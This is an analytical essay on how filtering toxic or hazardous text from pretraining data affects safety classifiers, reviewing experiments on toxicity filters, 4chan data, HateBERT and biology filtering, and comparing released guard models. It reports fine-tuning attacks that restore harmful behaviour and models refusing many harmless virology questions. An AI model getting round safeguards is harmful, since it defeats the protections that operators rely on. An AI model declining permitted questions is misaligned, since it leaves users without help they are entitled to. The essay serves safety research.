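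DynaHate's writers were trying to get past a classifier, much as some users try to get past a guard. If toxic web pages taught a model only slurs, the labelled examples used in fine-tuning could probably have taught it most of them. The large drop in performance on DynaHate suggests that the model also learns less obvious ways of expressing hatred from toxic pages, and that the labelled examples didn't replace this knowledge.

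Dataset size may also explain the difference. *Probing Critical Learning Dynamics of PLMs for Hate Speech Detection* (Masud, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes versions of ToxiGen with about 251,000 texts and DynaHate with about 41,000. The additional labelled examples may have offset the filter's effect on the ToxiGen results, or ToxiGen's machine-written statements may be more uniform and easier to learn. Testing these explanations would require fine-tuning the same models on ToxiGen samples of different sizes.

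The size of the DynaHate loss also depends heavily on one model, the one trained on C4 filtered at a threshold of 0.3. On the fourth round, filtering C4 at 0.5 lowered the score by 2.3 points, and tightening the threshold to 0.3 lowered it by another 6.3. Filtering the Pile at 0.3 kept almost the same share of the data, but the score fell only from 84.1 to 81.3. The 5.2% average for C4 is therefore best read as the high end of what the experiment found.

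### Less text or less toxic text

A toxicity filter also leaves a model with fewer documents to learn from, which could lower its scores whatever the removed documents contained. Longpre and colleagues also tested a quality filter that Google had used for earlier models. It keeps pages that resemble Wikipedia, books and a few selected sites. At its strictest, it kept only 45.6% of C4, less than any toxicity filter did. Toxicity identification still rose by 1.8% and toxic generation by 9.6%, so having less text can't be the whole reason toxicity filtering lowers scores.

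The quality filter probably did no harm because it left the toxic share of the data roughly unchanged. The researchers found little difference in profanity, toxicity or sexual content between documents rated high and low in quality. Since every model trained for the same number of steps, the model with quality-filtered data would have been trained on about as much toxic text as without the filter, with more repetition.

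They also removed whole sources from the Pile, one at a time. Here, too, the amount of text removed was a poor guide to the effect:

| Source removed | Share of the Pile | Identification | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl web pages | 26.9% | −1.9% | −4.8% |
| Code and mathematics | 19.1% | +0.2% | −0.1% |
| Biomedical articles | 14.9% | −0.2% | −1.2% |
| Web pages linked from Reddit | 6.9% | −1.5% | −1.4% |
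| Books | 6.9% | −1.3% | −2.7% |

Removing code from the pretraining data did not affect how well the model identified toxic text, although code makes up almost a fifth of the dataset. Removing web pages or books reduced identification most, and these sources also have the highest concentration of toxic text. Much of the toxic text in books is strong language and erotic scenes, so some of the text that helps a model recognise abuse may come from novels.

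But the last column points to a different explanation. The same sources that helped with toxicity also helped the models answer questions on unrelated subjects. The toxicity filters on C4 show the same pattern:

| Documents removed from C4 | Identification | Question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Least toxic (below 0.06) | +1.4% | +1.7% |
| Above 0.95 | −0.7% | +0.2% |
| Above 0.9 | −0.9% | −0.7% |
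| Above 0.7 | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Above 0.5 | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Above 0.3 | −5.2% | −2.7% |

At thresholds from 0.9 to 0.5, filtering lowered scores for question answering and for recognising toxicity by about the same percentage. The two columns use different measures, so equal percentages needn't mean equal losses. Still, the filters seem to have made the models somewhat worse at reading in general. The documents that Perspective marks as highly toxic are about 2.5 times as long as the average C4 document and have higher text quality than documents with low toxicity, so deleting them also removes a lot of long, well-written prose.

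A better experiment would compare the toxicity filter with one that removed equally long and well-written documents that aren't toxic. Without that control, we can't tell how much of the loss under the milder filters comes from missing toxic text in particular. The evidence that missing toxic text caused the loss is stronger for the strictest filter on C4, where identification fell almost twice as much as question answering and most of the drop in identification was on DynaHate.

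### One run per model

Pretraining 28 models left no budget for repeating them, and Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation. Their results do, however, contain an accidental repeat. They give scores for a model pretrained on all of C4 once beside the toxicity filters and once beside the quality filters, and the scores differ:

| Test | Beside the toxicity filters | Beside the quality filters |
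|---|---|---|
| Social Bias Frames | 91.2 | 93.1 |
| ToxiGen | 91.1 | 91.0 |
| DynaHate, round 3 | 89.0 | 87.4 |
| DynaHate, round 4 | 84.2 | 83.5 |
| Average | 88.9 | 88.8 |

The set-ups match as far as the researchers describe them, with the same dataset, model size and fine-tuning settings. The researchers don't explain the difference in scores, but they may have run either the fine-tuning or the pretraining twice. Either way, a score on one test can apparently change by almost 2 points with the same filter.

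The averages agree much better, perhaps partly by luck. The typical difference between the two columns on a single test (the root mean square) is about 1.3 points. If chance affects the four tests independently, the averages of two identical models would typically differ by about half as much, or 0.65 points. This estimate of the noise is very rough because it uses only four pairs of scores. Removing documents above 0.9 lowered the C4 average by 0.8 points, which could easily be chance. The threshold of 0.5 lowered it by 1.6 points, which probably isn't chance, and the threshold of 0.3 lowered it by 4.6, which almost certainly isn't.

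Other evidence also suggests that hate speech tests are noisy. Masud and colleagues froze versions of BERT that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training text, then trained a small classifier on each. Macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless text, ranged from 0.625 to 0.660 on the DynaHate data and from 0.675 to 0.731 on a set of tweets, but only from 0.767 to 0.771 on ToxiGen. ToxiGen is also the test on which the two unfiltered C4 models have similar scores, so its small loss from filtering may be more reliable than the larger losses on other tests.

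The order of the results is harder to attribute to chance. On both datasets, the average score falls each time the threshold becomes stricter. If the filters had no effect, five models would fall into that order once in 120 times on each dataset. Toxicity filtering very likely weakens identification, although the effect of any single mild filter is uncertain.

The noise matters more for the researchers' practical advice, which is to use the inverse filter for a model meant to identify toxicity. They recommend it because it scored best on every test in its table, raising the average by 1.2 points to 90.1. But the strictest quality filter reached an average of 90.3 and increased toxic generation by less. A developer choosing a base model for a classifier may therefore gain as much from higher-quality text as from more toxic text.

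### Adding text from 4chan

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added toxic text instead of removing it. They pretrained OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on C4 mixed with posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board. They kept the amount of C4 constant and raised the 4chan share from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, with two training runs for each mixture. Each mixture contained between 20.1 and 25.7 billion tokens, at most about a seventh of what Longpre and colleagues used.

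They had a theoretical reason to expect a benefit. A language model has to represent more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the directions that stand for different concepts overlap. The researchers define the entanglement of a concept as its largest overlap with any other:

E(i) = max |v(i) · v(j)| over all j ≠ i

Here v(i) is the direction for concept i, scaled to length 1. A value of 0 means the concept has its own direction, and 1 means it shares its direction completely with another concept. If a model has rarely met toxic text, its direction for toxicity might largely coincide with its direction for a concept such as politics or sex, and a probe would then confuse the two.

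Li and colleagues first tried this on a toy model with 12 patterns to represent in 4 dimensions. For N patterns in M dimensions, the average entanglement can't be lower than √((N − M) / ((N − 1)M)), which here is √(8/44), or about 0.43. The entanglement of well-represented patterns was about 0.8. It was higher for patterns that the researchers made rare in the training data, but fell towards the level of the other patterns as examples became more common.

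The larger models showed a similar but modest effect. OLMo-1B has 384 attention heads, the components that gather information from earlier tokens. The researchers trained a linear probe on each head to separate toxic from benign statements. They used 8,960 statements from ToxiGen and held back a fifth for testing. Average accuracy was about 0.9 percentage points higher in the model with 25% 4chan text than in the one with none (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). The improvement was clearest among the most accurate heads, which matter most for building a classifier.

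They also used probes trained on Jigsaw's comments to find each model's toxicity direction, then looked up the 50 tokens closest to it. They counted about 6 toxic words for the model trained on C4 alone and 11 for the model with 4chan text. When they asked the models whether a statement was toxic, with four examples in the prompt, the answers improved steadily as the 4chan share rose.

An average gain of 0.9 points is small for making 4chan a quarter of the training text. However, Li and colleagues measured it on ToxiGen, where removing toxic text had also lowered the AUC of Longpre and colleagues' models by only 0.9 points. The benefit might be larger on texts like DynaHate's, which Li and colleagues didn't test. The "clean" comparison model was probably also trained on some toxic pages, since C4 contains them. 4chan posts also differ from most web pages: they are short, informal and full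 of slang. Without a model trained on the same amount of ordinary forum chat, we can't be sure that the abuse caused the gain.

The experiment mainly aimed to make models less toxic. Li and colleagues steered the models by shifting the activations of 30 attention heads away from the toxicity direction as the models wrote. The table shows output toxicity, from 0 to 100, on prompts from ToxiGen and from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of unfinished texts that tend to draw out toxic continuations. The last column shows the model's loss on ordinary web text, where a higher number means worse predictions.

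| Pretraining text | Steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| C4 only | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| C4 only | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| With 10% from 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| With 10% from 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| With 10% from 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| With 10% from 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

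Before steering, the model trained with 4chan data wrote more toxic text than the C4 model. With weak steering, it became less toxic than the C4 model under medium steering and lost less of its general ability. Strong steering gave the lowest toxicity scores but greatly increased loss. At about equal loss (2.85 and 2.88), the 4chan model was much less toxic than the C4 model on ToxiGen but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts. A 4chan share of 10% in the pretraining data worked best, and above that the steered models became more toxic again.

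Ordinary safety training also worked better on the 4chan models in some cases. After training on pairs of better and worse answers, toxicity on ToxiGen was 38.9 for the model with no 4chan text and 27.5 for the one with 10%. After plain supervised fine-tuning, the figures were 39.3 and 37.6. This gives some support to the view Meta held when it left Llama 2's data unfiltered, that models trained on such data are easier to make safe. Steering can work well only if the direction it uses tracks toxicity, so its success agrees with the probe results. But the evidence about guards is indirect, because these experiments measure what a model writes, not how well it classifies text.

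### Continued pretraining on abusive comments

In *HateBERT*, Caselli, Basile and colleagues (2021) used less compute to increase exposure to toxic text by further pretraining a finished model, BERT, which Google had pretrained on books and Wikipedia. They collected about 1.5 million comments from communities that Reddit had banned for abusive or hateful content, and trained BERT on them for 100 passes. The training took 18 days on one GPU.

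The training clearly changed the model's predictions. For the gap in "Women are ___", BERT's top prediction was "excluded", while HateBERT's top three were all insults to women's intelligence. Yet fewer than one in five of the comments contained an explicitly offensive term, and much of the training text was ordinary conversation from hostile communities.

The researchers fine-tuned both models on three sets of labelled tweets, with 10,000 to 13,240 training examples each, about as many as Llama Guard had. The scores are macro F1, averaged over five runs:

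| Test set | What the labels mark | BERT | HateBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | Offensive language, including plain swearing | 0.803 | 0.809 |
| AbusEval | Insults aimed at a person or group | 0.727 | 0.765 |
| HatEval | Hate speech against migrants and women | 0.480 | 0.516 |

The standard deviation between runs was 0.006 to 0.008, so the first difference is too small to mean much, but the other two are fairly clear. HateBERT showed no reliable gain in detecting swearing, which a model can easily learn from the labelled tweets, but it gained almost 0.04 in detecting abuse aimed at people.

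HateBERT's advantage didn't always carry over to other datasets. When fine-tuned on HatEval and tested on the other two sets, it scored about 0.03 below BERT. In the other four combinations of training and test sets, it scored between 0.002 and 0.024 higher. The researchers attribute this pattern to the definitions behind the labels, since a model trained on a narrow definition of hate speech will miss other kinds of offensive language.

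Caselli and colleagues note that the retraining shifted BERT towards both social media and abuse. They didn't retrain BERT on ordinary Reddit comments, which would have separated the two effects. Masud and colleagues provide part of that comparison. They trained classifiers on several frozen models, and BERTweet, pretrained on 850 million tweets, did better than HateBERT. Plain BERT also matched HateBERT, and in several cases beat it, once they put a larger classifier on top.

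BERTweet's result suggests that training on short, informal posts explains a good part of HateBERT's gain, especially as most of the test data came from Twitter. It doesn't rule out a benefit from abusive text, because BERTweet's 850 million training tweets must include plenty of it. But a developer apparently doesn't have to collect text from the most abusive online communities to get that benefit, and a broad sample of online writing may work as well.

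### How much fine-tuning can repair

The third premise is that fine-tuning can't easily restore what filtering removes. Longpre and colleagues gave every filtered model the same fine-tuning as its unfiltered counterpart, and the gap remained. Fine-tuning covered 1.28 million examples, counting repeats. DynaHate has only about 41,000 texts, so each model must have gone through its training texts at least thirty times. More passes over the same texts would hardly have closed the gap, but new labeled texts might have, and the researchers didn't vary the number of labeled texts.

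Their work on the age of training data also found that fine-tuning doesn't fully erase the effect of pretraining. They pretrained models on web text from different years and fine-tuned each on tasks such as identifying the source of a news article. A one-year gap between the fine-tuning data and the test lowered scores by 2.8 points on average, compared with 0.4 points for a one-year gap between the pretraining data and the test. The age of the fine-tuning data therefore mattered about seven times as much. Toxicity classifiers may follow the same pattern, with labelled examples determining most of their performance and exposure to toxic text in pretraining adding a small benefit that those examples can't fully replace.

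Together, the HateBERT results give a hint of how many labels might be enough. HateBERT had a small advantage over BERT with 10,000 to 13,000 labelled tweets, but with roughly 250,000 labelled web pages it had none over the general-purpose models that Mendu and colleagues tested. The tests differ too much to prove that the extra labels caused the change.

Fine-tuning attacks, in which someone trains a model further to make it behave harmfully, provide only weak evidence against the third premise. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), variants of a model that Maini and colleagues had pretrained on filtered data didn't consistently resist these attacks better than unfiltered models. If a modest amount of training can bring back harmful behaviour in a filtered model, it may also bring back the ability to recognise such behaviour. The evidence is weak because a model can learn to comply with harmful requests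 without learning to judge them.

No known experiment compares guards fine-tuned from versions of the same base model pretrained with and without toxicity filtering. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), which benchmarks filtering strategies, cites only Longpre and colleagues on how filtering affects toxicity classification. Their models are small by current standards and were pretrained on much less text than current models. If C4's toxic pages are of average length, the model trained on unfiltered C4 saw about 4 billion toxic tokens. A base model pretrained on 10 trillion tokens would see 10 billion even if a filter had reduced the toxic share to 0.1%. All the models in that experiment were trained on the same total amount of text, so the results can't show whether the share of toxic text or the absolute amount matters. If the absolute amount matters, filters like these may do much less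 harm to the base model of a current guard.

The missing experiment would take little compute once the base models exist. Someone could fine-tune each of the six models that Li and colleagues pretrained on different amounts of WildGuard's data, from 1,000 examples to the full set of about 87,000, and test the resulting guards on both plain and disguised abuse. If the third premise is right, the guard whose base model saw no 4chan text would still perform worse than the others when fine-tuned on the full set.

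## Filtering out hazardous technical knowledge

Toxicity filters miss most scientific writing about dangerous technology, so developers who want to keep such knowledge out of a model have to filter by subject, using a word list or a classifier that picks out technical writing about weapons or pathogens.

The removed scientific papers also matter to a guard in a different way from hateful forum posts. A model trained on many hateful posts has seen examples of the kind of writing a guard has to catch. But a guard mostly classifies users' questions and chatbots' answers, and rarely scientific papers, so the papers matter only if it needs their content to understand what a user is seeking or what an answer would let someone do.

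### How much the filters remove

Anthropic tried this kind of filtering on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, pretrained pairs of models from scratch, one on ordinary data and the other on data without the documents that a classifier had marked as harmful. They tested both on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge related to such weapons. Accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gives 25%, they count this as a reduction of a third:

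(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33

Anthropic found no significant drop in general knowledge, code, prose or ordinary chemistry and biology. But even the unfiltered model scored only 33.7% on hazardous knowledge, which is what someone would score by knowing 12% of the answers and guessing the rest. Filtering lowered the equivalent figure from 12% to 8%. Anthropic describes the model only as medium-sized and doesn't report how much text it removed.

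In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered more heavily and tested more strictly. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their stronger filter dropped every document with at least two terms from a list of specialist biology vocabulary. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.4% in a final stage on selected data. A milder version used a classifier in the final stage to keep flagged documents that it judged harmless, and dropped only 5.0% there.

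WMDP's biology questions are easy to game, since always picking the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers therefore also compared the probabilities a model gave to each answer when it couldn't see the alternatives. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers observed no loss of unrelated abilities.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens as well as whole documents. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities, so the researchers removed medical text as a harmless stand-in. Their document classifier marked 18% of the web pages as medical, but only about half of the tokens on those pages were medical, and most of the other pages also contained a few medical tokens. A document filter therefore discards a lot of unrelated text and still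 lets some medical text through.

The token filter either masks medical tokens, so the model sees them but isn't trained to predict them, or removes them and puts a placeholder in their place. At the largest size, the model with medical tokens removed predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the model matched an unfiltered one trained with about 1/30 of the compute. Filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions but normally on subjects outside biology and medicine.

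However, filtering can make models worse at neighbouring subjects. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, repeated the medical experiment with models of up to about a billion parameters. They also tried suppression, in which they filtered documents and, every 50 training steps, trained the model to be worse at predicting some of the removed ones. The table gives results for their largest models. The middle columns show the increase in loss on the correct answers relative to the unfiltered model, where a higher loss means the model gave those answers a lower probability. The last column shows how much medical fine-tuning text each model needed to predict medical papers as well as the unfiltered model did.

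| Method | General questions | Biology questions | Medical questions | Tokens to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +0.03 | +0.44 | +1.27 | 100,000 |
| Token filtering | +0.12 | +1.01 | +3.04 | 230,000 |
| Filtering and suppression | +0.16 | +0.59 | +4.09 | 2,090,000 |

Both kinds of filtering harmed knowledge of biology about a third as much as they harmed knowledge of medicine. This damage could cause a safety classifier to flag harmless biology questions by mistake.

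The last column bears on the premise that a small amount of fine-tuning can't restore what filtering removes. After document filtering, 100,000 tokens were enough to restore it, roughly the length of a novel. Yet the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens of hazardous biology. The results probably differ because a model can get much better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, whereas *Deep Ignorance* tested for particular facts. A guard developer could probably restore familiarity with a field's language using little text, but restoring the facts might take far more than a guard's fine-tuning data contains.

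### Hazardous information in the input

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues had a chat model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of hazardous biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract but trivial with it. When the input included the abstract, the filtered models did well, much like the unfiltered one.

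They treat this as a weakness, because a chatbot with a search tool could look up what the filter had removed. For a guard it is an advantage, because an operator could describe a dangerous technique in the policy, and a guard with a filtered base could probably apply the description. Operators don't have to show the policy to users, so a detailed policy would help an attacker only if it leaked.

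The test was easier than a guard's job, though, because each abstract contained the answer and the model only had to find it. A guard has to match a vague or misleading request to a general description, which someone must have thought to include in the policy.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried circuit breaking, further training that scrambles a model's activations when it processes hazardous text. Models trained this way often failed the questions even when given the abstract. The researchers suggest combining circuit breaking with filtering in released models, but a model with both could be a poor base for a guard. The guard might still detect from the scrambled activations that a text is about a forbidden subject, but it would have trouble working out what the text says about it.

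### Recognising an unfamiliar subject

A guard must at least recognize that a message concerns a dangerous subject. Rathi and Radford tested a similar ability by fitting a linear probe to each of their models to separate medical tokens from others. Probes on filtered models did only slightly worse than probes on unfiltered models, and the gap shrank as the models grew. Evidently, a model that fails medical exams can still support a classifier that identifies medical text.

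The probes trained on about 2 million labelled tokens, and medicine has a distinctive vocabulary, so they may have learned much of the subject from the labels. Adding more medical text to pretraining also made little difference. When Rathi and Radford built the classifier for their filter, they tried making medical papers half of its pretraining text. Its F1 went from 0.830 to 0.834 on one test set and from 0.880 to 0.877 on another.

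They also tested refusals by fine-tuning their largest chat models to decline consumer health questions but answer ordinary requests, then trying new examples of both. The model pretrained with medical tokens removed declined about twice as many health questions as the unfiltered model, but not noticeably more ordinary requests. The model pretrained with medical tokens masked declined slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered one. The model pretrained with document filtering declined ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

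In another version, the models had to produce a single refusal token instead of a sentence. This resembles a guard producing "unsafe" as its first token under a policy that prohibits only medical questions. The model trained with token removal again far outperformed the unfiltered model, while the document-filtered model now did only slightly worse than the unfiltered one. Filtering out a subject therefore doesn't necessarily stop a model from learning to recognize questions about it.

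Rathi and Radford suggest that the filtered model only has to separate tokens it has trained on from tokens it hasn't. Toxic text can't be separated this way, because the same words appear in harmless text and only their use makes it toxic. If they are right, this would explain why filtering out toxic text weakened recognition in the experiments by Longpre and colleagues, while filtering out medicine did little damage.

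However, a guard that relied on unfamiliarity might flag any subject that was rare in pretraining, such as an obscure craft, and might be unable to tell which rule a message breaks. Rathi and Radford trained probes on their smallest models to distinguish texts about neurology from texts about infectious disease. Probes on the token-filtered models could separate either subject from non-medical text about as well as probes on the unfiltered model, but were much worse at telling the two subjects apart. Probes on document-filtered models did better than those on token-filtered ones at telling them apart. The token-filtered models' weakness might disappear at larger sizes, as it nearly did for the simpler task of recognising medicine.

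### Why refusals are indirect evidence

A chatbot may refuse a question because it doesn't know the answer, and filtering its pretraining data increases the number of such questions. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) uses matched pairs of requests to separate these refusals from those made for safety. One request might ask for a fictional person's private records, and the other for a real person's. A chatbot has reason to decline both, but only the request about the real person poses a danger. A filtered chatbot that declines hazardous questions out of ignorance may look safe without being able to tell a dangerous question from one that is merely obscure.

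Rathi and Radford's models also had to refuse an entire subject. A real policy separates hazardous questions from harmless ones within a subject, since most questions about viruses are harmless. Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, studied this distinction in ordinary chat models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They plotted one model's activations for hazardous biology questions and harmless virology questions in two dimensions. The region that held 90% of the hazardous questions also held 43% of the harmless ones.

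After plain refusal training, that model declined 97 of 166 harmless virology questions. Lee and colleagues then tried teaching it the hazardous answers as well, behind a special marker that the operator never uses in normal service. The model now declined only 33 of the harmless questions. They measured this kind of precision as follows:

selectivity = 1 − (refusal rate on harmless questions / refusal rate on hazardous questions)

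In a version with open-ended answers, the model declined 94.7% of hazardous questions and 48.2% of harmless ones after plain refusal training, a selectivity of 0.49. With the hazardous answers included, it declined 87.9% and 30.1%, a selectivity of 0.66.

To test whether knowledge made the difference, the researchers varied the share of correct answers in the hazardous training data from 30% to 100%. Across 24 runs, selectivity rose with the model's accuracy on hazardous questions (rank correlation 0.54). This is the most direct support for the view that a model needs dangerous knowledge to distinguish it precisely from harmless material.

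But Lee and colleagues used an unfiltered model for these runs. It could already answer 79% of WMDP's biology questions, so giving it wrong answers taught it falsehoods rather than leaving it ignorant. The harmless examples in their fine-tuning data came from general chat, common-sense questions and school science, and included no virology questions. A guard developer could label a few thousand harmless questions about viruses, much as Rao and colleagues included harmless prompts with alarming words in WildGuard's data. That might help the guard distinguish harmless questions from dangerous ones without any extra dangerous knowledge.

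### Judging prompts

The case for filtering looks strong when a guard judges prompts. People who want dangerous information usually have to say roughly what they want, and news reports and general science texts contain most of the words they would use. Rathi and Radford removed as much of their subject as they could, and their models could still learn to recognise questions about it. A filter for weapons knowledge would leave far more related text. The operator can also name forbidden subjects in the policy, and the open-book test suggests that a filtered model can use that information.

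Filtering could hurt the classifier's accuracy more when a request doesn't name its subject, such as a question about a single step in a laboratory procedure. A general article is unlikely to explain where that step can lead. Even an expert might not be able to label such a request confidently, because the step can also have innocent uses. The classifier's knowledge matters most when the request contains just enough technical detail for an expert to guess its purpose.

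Filtering may also cause a model to miss the technical meaning of an everyday word. When Rathi and Radford asked their models how to tell a cold from Covid, the unfiltered model described symptoms. All three filtered models took "cold" to mean low temperature, at least in part, and one advised that a reading below 40°F probably meant a cold. These were small models, and the filter had targeted all of medicine, but a safety classifier with a similar gap could miss a dangerous request because its key word usually means something harmless.

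A guard with specialist knowledge might do better on requests that describe an effect instead of naming a substance. Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, collected 631 prompts that ask a chatbot to design a harmful protein by describing what it should do. They report that general-purpose guards were largely inadequate for these prompts. They then fine-tuned a small guard from a language model pretrained on biomedical papers and placed it in front of 32 chat models. The share of prompts that produced a protein sequence flagged by screening software fell to 0.5% or less for every model.

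This fits the idea that a guard's base model should be trained on the field. But Quan and colleagues also fine-tuned the guard for biology, which may explain the improvement by itself. The base model's biomedical training data probably included much ordinary science that a weapons filter would keep, so the result doesn't show that training on hazardous papers was necessary.

### Judging responses

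A response guard might have to judge whether an answer would work, which seems to require more knowledge. Rathi and Radford asked their models how adults usually get botulism, a form of poisoning that mostly comes from contaminated food. The model pretrained with masked medical tokens gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. A guard made from that model would be unlikely to distinguish a correct answer about botulism from a ridiculous one.

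How much this matters depends on the policy. Under a rule against detailed instructions on a dangerous subject, the guard has to recognise the subject and notice quantities, materials and steps. Ordinary recipes and chemistry lessons teach a model what instructions look like, and the user's question usually reveals the subject even if the answer doesn't name it. Neither such a policy nor the benchmark by Waibl and colleagues requires the guard to check whether the instructions are accurate.

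Incorrect answers may still contain hazardous details. Lee and colleagues tested a model after unlearning, which is meant to erase hazardous knowledge from a finished model. It answered 91% of the hazardous questions incorrectly, but at least one of three language models used as judges found usable details, such as procedures or quantities, in 14% of its answers. The figure was 39% on the 142 questions whose correct answers were themselves usable. A guard that passed every incorrect answer could therefore let through dangerous material, and one that flagged technical detail regardless of accuracy would be safer.

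Such a guard would also block harmless text more often. A safety procedure and a method of attack can share materials and steps, and a legitimate question about a dangerous subject may get a technical but harmless answer. To allow that answer, the guard has to distinguish widely available details from those that would give an attacker real help. It could plausibly have learned this distinction from the removed papers, so filtering is more likely to weaken this ability than the ability to recognise a prompt's subject.

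Even unfiltered language models can't reliably judge some responses. Quan and colleagues had language models judge the protein sequences that chatbots produced, and the best judge caught only 17.5% of those that the screening software flagged as both biologically plausible and toxic. The software makes predictions and doesn't prove that a protein would be harmful, but the gap between it and the judges is large. A reader without special tools can't tell what a protein does from the letters of its sequence. Filtering the pretraining data could hardly make a guard much worse at this task, because unfiltered models are already bad at it.

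An operator would have to add a tool to screen for such sequences, and that tool could have a similar problem if its developer built it on a filtered model. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that the developers of the biological models Evo 2 and ESM3-open left certain viral genomes or proteins out of the training data. A classifier based on one of these models might miss dangerous sequences for lack of examples, even if a guard based on an ordinary language model could recognise the request that led to them.

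### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have fine-tuned safety classifiers from two versions of the same base model, one pretrained on data with hazardous knowledge filtered out and the other on unfiltered data. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard was fine-tuned from a filtered base model, but OpenAI hasn't released an unfiltered version of that model for comparison.

Researchers could run the experiment now, because O'Brien and colleagues have released both their filtered and unfiltered models. They could fine-tune each on the same data, such as WildGuard's training set with additional biology examples, and compare the resulting guards on several tests:

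| Test | What to measure | What a worse score for the filtered base would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Direct requests for hazardous knowledge | Recall at a fixed rate of false alarms | Ordinary science text isn't enough to recognise the subject |
| Requests that don't name their subject | Recall at the same rate | Recognising indirect requests takes removed knowledge |
| Harmless questions about nearby subjects | False-alarm rate | Filtering has blurred the line between safe and dangerous biology |
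| General and detailed answers to the same questions | AUPRC | The guard needs removed knowledge to recognise useful detail |
| Harmful and harmless answers with equal detail | AUPRC | The guard needs removed knowledge to judge what the details would do |

The researchers should run every test with a short policy and again with one that explains the dangerous subjects. If the longer policy closed the gap, the guard would need the information but could get it from the policy instead of from pretraining. Repeating the fine-tuning with 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 labelled examples would show how quickly labels can make up for filtering. Hate speech could serve as a control because the biology filter removed little of it. A large gap there would suggest some other difference between the models.

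The released models may be too weak for the hardest tests. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model reached about 50% on WMDP's biology questions, barely above the score from always picking the longest answer. If neither guard could judge a technical response, equal scores would be weak evidence about larger models. Experts would also have to write and label dangerous answers that the researchers couldn't safely publish. Medicine could again stand in for the hazardous subject. Under a policy that forbids certain kinds of medical advice, doctors could label the answers and other researchers could check the results.

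## Guard models whose base models were filtered

Until someone runs those experiments, released guards offer a rough check on the argument. Several companies have fine-tuned guards from base models whose pretraining data they had filtered. If a guard needs harmful text in pretraining, these guards should perform badly, or at least worse than Llama Guard, whose base model was pretrained on data that Meta did not filter for toxicity.

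### What the developers filtered

Google built ShieldGemma on Gemma 2. According to *Gemma 2*, Google filtered the pretraining data with the same techniques as for the first Gemma models. Google DeepMind's *Gemma* (2024) describes these as simple rules and trained classifiers that remove "harmful or low-quality content". Neither description says how much text Google removed or what it counted as harmful.

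Google trained the versions of Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters by distillation, in which a small model learns to match the probabilities that a larger model, the teacher, gives to each possible next token. A teacher trained on toxic text could in principle pass on some of the knowledge that filtering had kept out of the smaller model's data. The teacher for the 9-billion-parameter model was apparently the 27-billion-parameter version, whose training data Google had also filtered.

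IBM makes the Granite Guardian family of guards from its Granite 3.0 chat models. IBM (2024) says that it filtered the training data of all Granite models for "objectionable content". IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI* specifies hate speech, profanity, bias and pirated material. *Efficient Models for the Detection of Hate, Abuse and Profanity* (2024) explains how such a filter can work. A classifier scores every sentence, and the developer discards a document if too many of its sentences score above a threshold. This would discard a page of abuse but usually keep a news report that quotes one slur. For its programming models, IBM instead counted words from a list, a cruder method described in *Granite Code Models* (2024). These sources do not establish how much text IBM removed for Granite 3.0.

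OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company removed harmful content, especially about dangerous biology, from the models' pretraining data. It reused GPT-4o's filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) adds that OpenAI cut several biology datasets by about half.

Microsoft selected the web pages for its Phi-3 models by "educational level" and added text written by language models. The *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) explains that a small model has limited capacity, so Microsoft left out facts such as the result of a particular football match to make room for text that teaches reasoning. This selection would exclude most pages of insults, even though it doesn't target toxicity, but it might keep a chemistry lesson about poisons.

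The table compares guards built on these models with Llama Guard. The scores are F1 in percent on two public tests, OpenAI's moderation set and ToxicChat. The scores for the first two guards come from *ShieldGemma*, those for the third from *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024), and those for the two versions of a guard developed at Salesforce from *BingoGuard* (Yin, Laban and colleagues, 2025). A dash means there is no known comparable score.

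| Guard | Base model | Reported filtering of the base model's data | OpenAI's set | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (7B) | Llama 2, pretrained only | None for toxicity | 75.8 | 61.6 |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | Gemma 2, chat | Harmful or low-quality content | 82.1 | 69.4 |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 (8B) | Granite 3.0, chat | Hate speech, profanity, bias | 74.5 | 64.9 |
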